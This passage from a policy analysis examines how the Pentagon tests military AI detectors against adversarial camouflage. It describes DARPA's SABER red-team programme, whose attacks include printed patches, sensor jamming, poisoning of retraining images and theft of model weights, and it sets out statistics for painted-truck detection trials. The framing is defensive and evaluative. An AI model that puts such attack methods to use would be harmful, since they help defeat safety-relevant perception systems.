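The operational test office is the Pentagon's most independent judge of whether a weapon works, because it does not develop or buy weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. Its duties under directive 3000.09 did not change, but it has about half as many people to set standards, examine test plans and evaluate results.

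Cheap drones with a single camera are among the systems most easily fooled by paint, but they were already likely to get less attention from the Department of Defense's independent test office. The office approves test plans only for major programmes and those that officials place under its oversight. The department's directive still requires the armed service to test such a drone realistically, however it was bought, but the office may never check how the service does so.

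According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a small Pentagon office for unmanned systems handles developmental testing, and a joint task force on autonomous warfare handles operational testing along with training and deployment. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September 2026, is supposed to turn the military's scattered drone efforts into an Autonomous Warfare Command.

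Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project must reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January. The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, "operationalize adaptation" and win the "cost exchange". Adapting to an opponent's paint could fall under "operationalize adaptation", but the mission statement includes nothing about testing or countermeasures.

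Section 917 of the Senate's version of the defence authorisation act for 2027 would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Only the Senate's bill contained the provision when the National Law Review described it. Such a command could move quickly, because the people who find a blind spot would work beside the people who retrain the model. But it would also be testing drones it had promised to field on time, which would give its commander a reason to choose easy trials. An independent office with half its former staff would have less capacity to object.

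General guidance on how to test AI exists. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023), a US National Academies report for the Air Force, recommended that the service appoint a senior officer or civilian to champion AI testing. The Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. But three months later, DARPA concluded that the military still lacked a working method for testing AI against a deliberate attacker.

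### SABER

That conclusion comes from DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals. According to the call, the Pentagon had a well-established process for testing operational cybersecurity but "no well-developed capability" for AI security. SABER is meant to provide that capability by building a model red team, a group that attacks a system as an opponent would to find its weaknesses.

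In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, lists six phases of cybersecurity testing, from understanding the requirements to a full adversarial assessment. For AI security, he shows only tentative versions of the first three. He adds that the Pentagon had no test ground for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying and employing them. Bastian was making the case for his own programme, so he had a reason to emphasise what was missing. But the gaps he describes are specific, and the operational test office is one of SABER's partners, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*.

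On the public page for its *SABER* programme, DARPA puts the word "theoretical" in quotation marks and says that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". This is consistent with the field tests of printed patches, which took place outdoors but used researchers' own detectors and no opposing force. The risk to systems in service is therefore largely unknown, and not necessarily small. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said researchers had not fully explored how an opponent could combine several weaknesses to cause real harm.

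#### Four kinds of attack

SABER therefore combines physical techniques, adversarial AI, cyber operations and electronic warfare, which DARPA abbreviates to PACE. The call for proposals gives an example of each. A team might print patches on material that resists glare and reproduces colours accurately, or use emissions to disturb several sensors at once. It might also break into a data store and poison the images used for retraining, or steal a model's internal numbers and use them to compute a better patch.

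The programme covers attacks that affect the AI. That includes making a vehicle's perception model steer it wrongly, even if the attackers hack their way in, but not taking over the steering directly. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that people had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

This breadth suits an assessment of overall risk, but it could obscure the risk from paint or printed patches alone. If attackers design a successful patch using a model stolen by hacking, the result is little evidence of what an opponent with no network access could do. DARPA could separate the two cases because it plans experiments at four levels of access, from full knowledge of the model (white-box) to "hidden-box", according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The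 attackers must also consider several sensors at once, and the experiments will vary how conspicuous the attacks are.

#### Two exercises

The programme consists of two exercises of nine months each:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar and radar | Ordinary camera, possibly a thermal one |
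| Attackers' aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed on its way to a goal | Make reconnaissance and strike missions fail |

Only the second exercise is close to the problem of finding a truck. The ground vehicle has to recognise terrain it can drive over, so a pattern that makes it brake for a nonexistent rock would count as a successful attack but would show nothing about target detection.

Each exercise includes four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine, and each lasts at least seven days. In the first, the red team uses only existing techniques, to establish a baseline. Bastian's slides give the score for the red team as

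*R* = 1 / (*θ*P × *P* + *θ*T × *T* + *θ*C × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three weights *θ* add up to one. The goal for the last experiment is a score 40 percent above the baseline.

Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres per hour slows to 15 under attack, so *P* is 0.75. With *T* and *C* both at 0.5 and equal weights, *R* is 1.71. If the team halves its time and cost, *R* rises 40 percent to 2.40, even though the attack still slows the vehicle only to 15. The score therefore measures the attackers' efficiency, and someone deciding whether to field the vehicle would need *P* on its own.

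The formula is also unclear for drones. The slides pair the mission success rate with the failure rate. Dividing failure by success would give the red team a lower score for a more damaging attack. The formula works as intended only if *P* compares the success rate under attack with the normal success rate.

#### Contracts and timing

DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3,888,370 contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). The contract runs until 31 January 2028. HigherGov (2026) counts 51 bids under the solicitation. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award of about $4.7 million on the same day but leaves the recipient's name blank.

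The software company Kitware won the contract most closely related to sensor-only attacks, a two-year, $4 million award it announced in May (Kitware, 2026). Kitware leads the development of physical-world attacks together with Scientific Systems Company, which specializes in autonomous systems, and will take part in field tests.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results. If the schedule in Bastian's slides started with the first contracts in February 2026, four months of preparation ended in May and the ground-vehicle exercise runs until about February 2027. The drone exercise would then end around November 2027, and writing up the methods would take two more months. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating on 1 October 2027, before the drone exercise would end.

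Many of the exercises' findings may stay secret, because participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. According to DARPA's answers to bidders, the programme does not develop defences, although the red team will share feedback with the makers of the systems it attacks. The makers and their military customers will have to use that feedback to build better detectors.

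Some coverage has presented SABER as a cyber programme. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that researchers needed ways to assess how vulnerable military AI is to "enemy cyber attack", and cited DARPA officials as warning that no such methods exist. DARPA's call for proposals, however, describes cybersecurity testing as the part that is well established. The article mentions physical techniques and patches, but a reader could easily conclude that a cyber office is responsible for the work.

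### Designing a trial with painted trucks

SABER may eventually provide tools and experienced attackers, but each programme will still need to test its own detector. For example, an army that wants to know whether an opponent can hide trucks from a particular reconnaissance drone by altering how the trucks look would need to test that drone's detector.

The drone should fly at the heights its operators use, including some at which a roof panel spans only a few pixels. Its camera should view the trucks from directly overhead, at a slant and from near the horizon. The flights should cover high sun, low sun and overcast light, with some trucks moving and others still. A drone with a thermal camera should also be tested at night. DARPA's call for proposals lists many of the same conditions and adds weather and glare.

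Testers should show each truck in its standard paint, with a plain panel as a control, with a computed pattern on a panel of the same size, and in hand-painted stripes. They should also send civilian trucks down the road and put out decoys, because engineers could otherwise make a detector find every painted truck by lowering its threshold until it flags everything.

Testers should define how much the people who design the patterns know about the drone. One group might have only public models and photographs of the drone, another a sample of its training pictures, and another its complete model, as if the opponent had recovered a crashed drone. If testers report each group's results separately, commanders can see how much more vulnerable their drones become when an enemy obtains one.

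The trial should also include the operator. Testers can record whether the detector reported the truck, whether the tracker kept following it, and whether the operator, watching the usual number of video feeds, noticed it.

#### How many runs are enough

Three heights, three angles, two kinds of light and four coverings make 72 combinations. If each run takes 20 minutes and the drone can fly ten hours a day, a seven-day event allows 210 runs, or fewer than three per combination. So few runs prove very little, so the testers will have to concentrate on the conditions that matter most.

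As in the test with model vehicles, the highest success rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence after *n* independent runs without a success is

*p*max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 runs, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so *p*max is 0.139. A pattern that failed in all 20 runs may therefore still hide up to about 14 percent of trucks. The table also shows *p*max for a pattern that succeeds once.

| Independent runs | Limit after no success | Limit after one success |
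|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 percent | 22 percent |
| 60 | 5 percent | 8 percent |
| 210 | 1.4 percent | 2.2 percent |

A commander who sends drones over a convoy of 100 trucks might accept losing sight of five trucks but not 14. In that case, 20 test runs are too few.

To keep the runs independent, testers should change the truck, the place and the time of day, and remove and reattach the panel between runs.

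Requiring that a pattern never succeed in 60 runs is also a harsh test for the detector. If the pattern hides only 2 percent of trucks, the chance of no success in 60 runs is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30 percent, so a good detector would fail the trial about 70 percent of the time. The army can avoid this by planning more runs and allowing a small number of successes, as long as it sets that number beforehand.

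Comparing a pattern with its control takes still more flights. Suppose the detector misses 10 percent of trucks with a plain panel and 25 percent with a computed pattern. Testers need about 100 runs with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. If the computed pattern raises the miss rate only to 15 percent, they need almost 700 runs with each. Testing for a difference that small may not be worth the flying time, because an opponent gains little from it.

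#### An opponent who learns

The limits in the table apply only to the patterns that the red team tried, and an opponent will choose whatever works best. Suppose the red team has ten designs. One hides trucks half the time, and the others never work. If each design gets two runs, there is a 25 percent chance that the good one fails both times and the team discards it. If it works once, the overall result is one success in 20, or 5 percent. An opponent would paint the good design on every truck and hide half of them.

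The red team should use a first round to find its most promising designs and a second to measure the best ones with fresh runs, because a design may have led the first round by luck. Between rounds, the team should learn which trucks the drone found, since an opponent would learn this by watching which ones it attacked.

The engineers should also have a chance to respond. After the second round, they could retrain the detector on pictures of the successful design while the red team prepares a new one. Testers would measure how many days the fix took, whether it worked, whether it made the detector worse at finding ordinary trucks, and whether it made the detector better at finding the new design. Directive 3000.09 already requires a test of how quickly engineers can reprogram a weapon, and this round would give them a realistic reason to do it.

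### The case against a new office

Camouflage is much older than object detectors. Waltzman and Szayna, who want stronger institutions for machine-learning security, acknowledge that deception "is as old as warfare itself". Commanders expect the enemy to hide vehicles and put out dummies, intelligence staff photograph new paint schemes, and testers know how to hide a truck under a net. The Pentagon asked for tests against adaptive adversaries in 2012, five years before researchers computed the first adversarial patch. On this view, striped trucks are another countermeasure, to be handled by the people who already handle the others.

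A new office could even slow the response, because it would have to request pictures of enemy vehicles from the intelligence staff, the model from the programme manager and flying time from a test range. In the earlier example of a painter who changes the pattern every 30 days, defenders needed 21 days and 6 hours to notice each pattern and install a fix. If a new office added five days of paperwork, the patterns would work 87.5 percent of the time instead of 71 percent.

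The argument is persuasive that the programme's engineers should fix a detector, since only they can retrain it. It is less persuasive about testing, because experience with human observers transfers poorly to software. Someone who judges camouflage by eye would immediately reject zebra stripes, and an ordinary trial with nets and green paint would never reveal whether a detector misses a striped target. A programme manager on a deadline also has little reason to look for such failures.

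Separate programmes may also fail to learn from each other. Waltzman and Szayna point to computer security, where the first emergency response centre opened weeks after the Morris worm spread across the internet in November 1988. Within two years there were many teams, but they did not coordinate when another worm spread, which led to an international forum in 1990. Both steps followed visible attacks. A truck that a perception system misses attracts no such attention, so armies may have to set up a way to share lessons before an attack forces them to.

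A small team could run that exchange. It could keep a secret library of enemy paint schemes, panels and decoys, lend its red team to programmes too small to have their own, and leave the repairs to each programme's engineers. Britain assigns responsibility without a large new organisation. Under JSP 936, the defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, each major part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. An American service could likewise name one person in each programme to receive reports of missed trucks and send the pictures to the engineers.

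The people who write a detector's requirements could add the remaining tests without a new office. If they set a minimum detection rate for trucks with unfamiliar paint and panels, and a maximum false alarm rate for decoys, Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check both.
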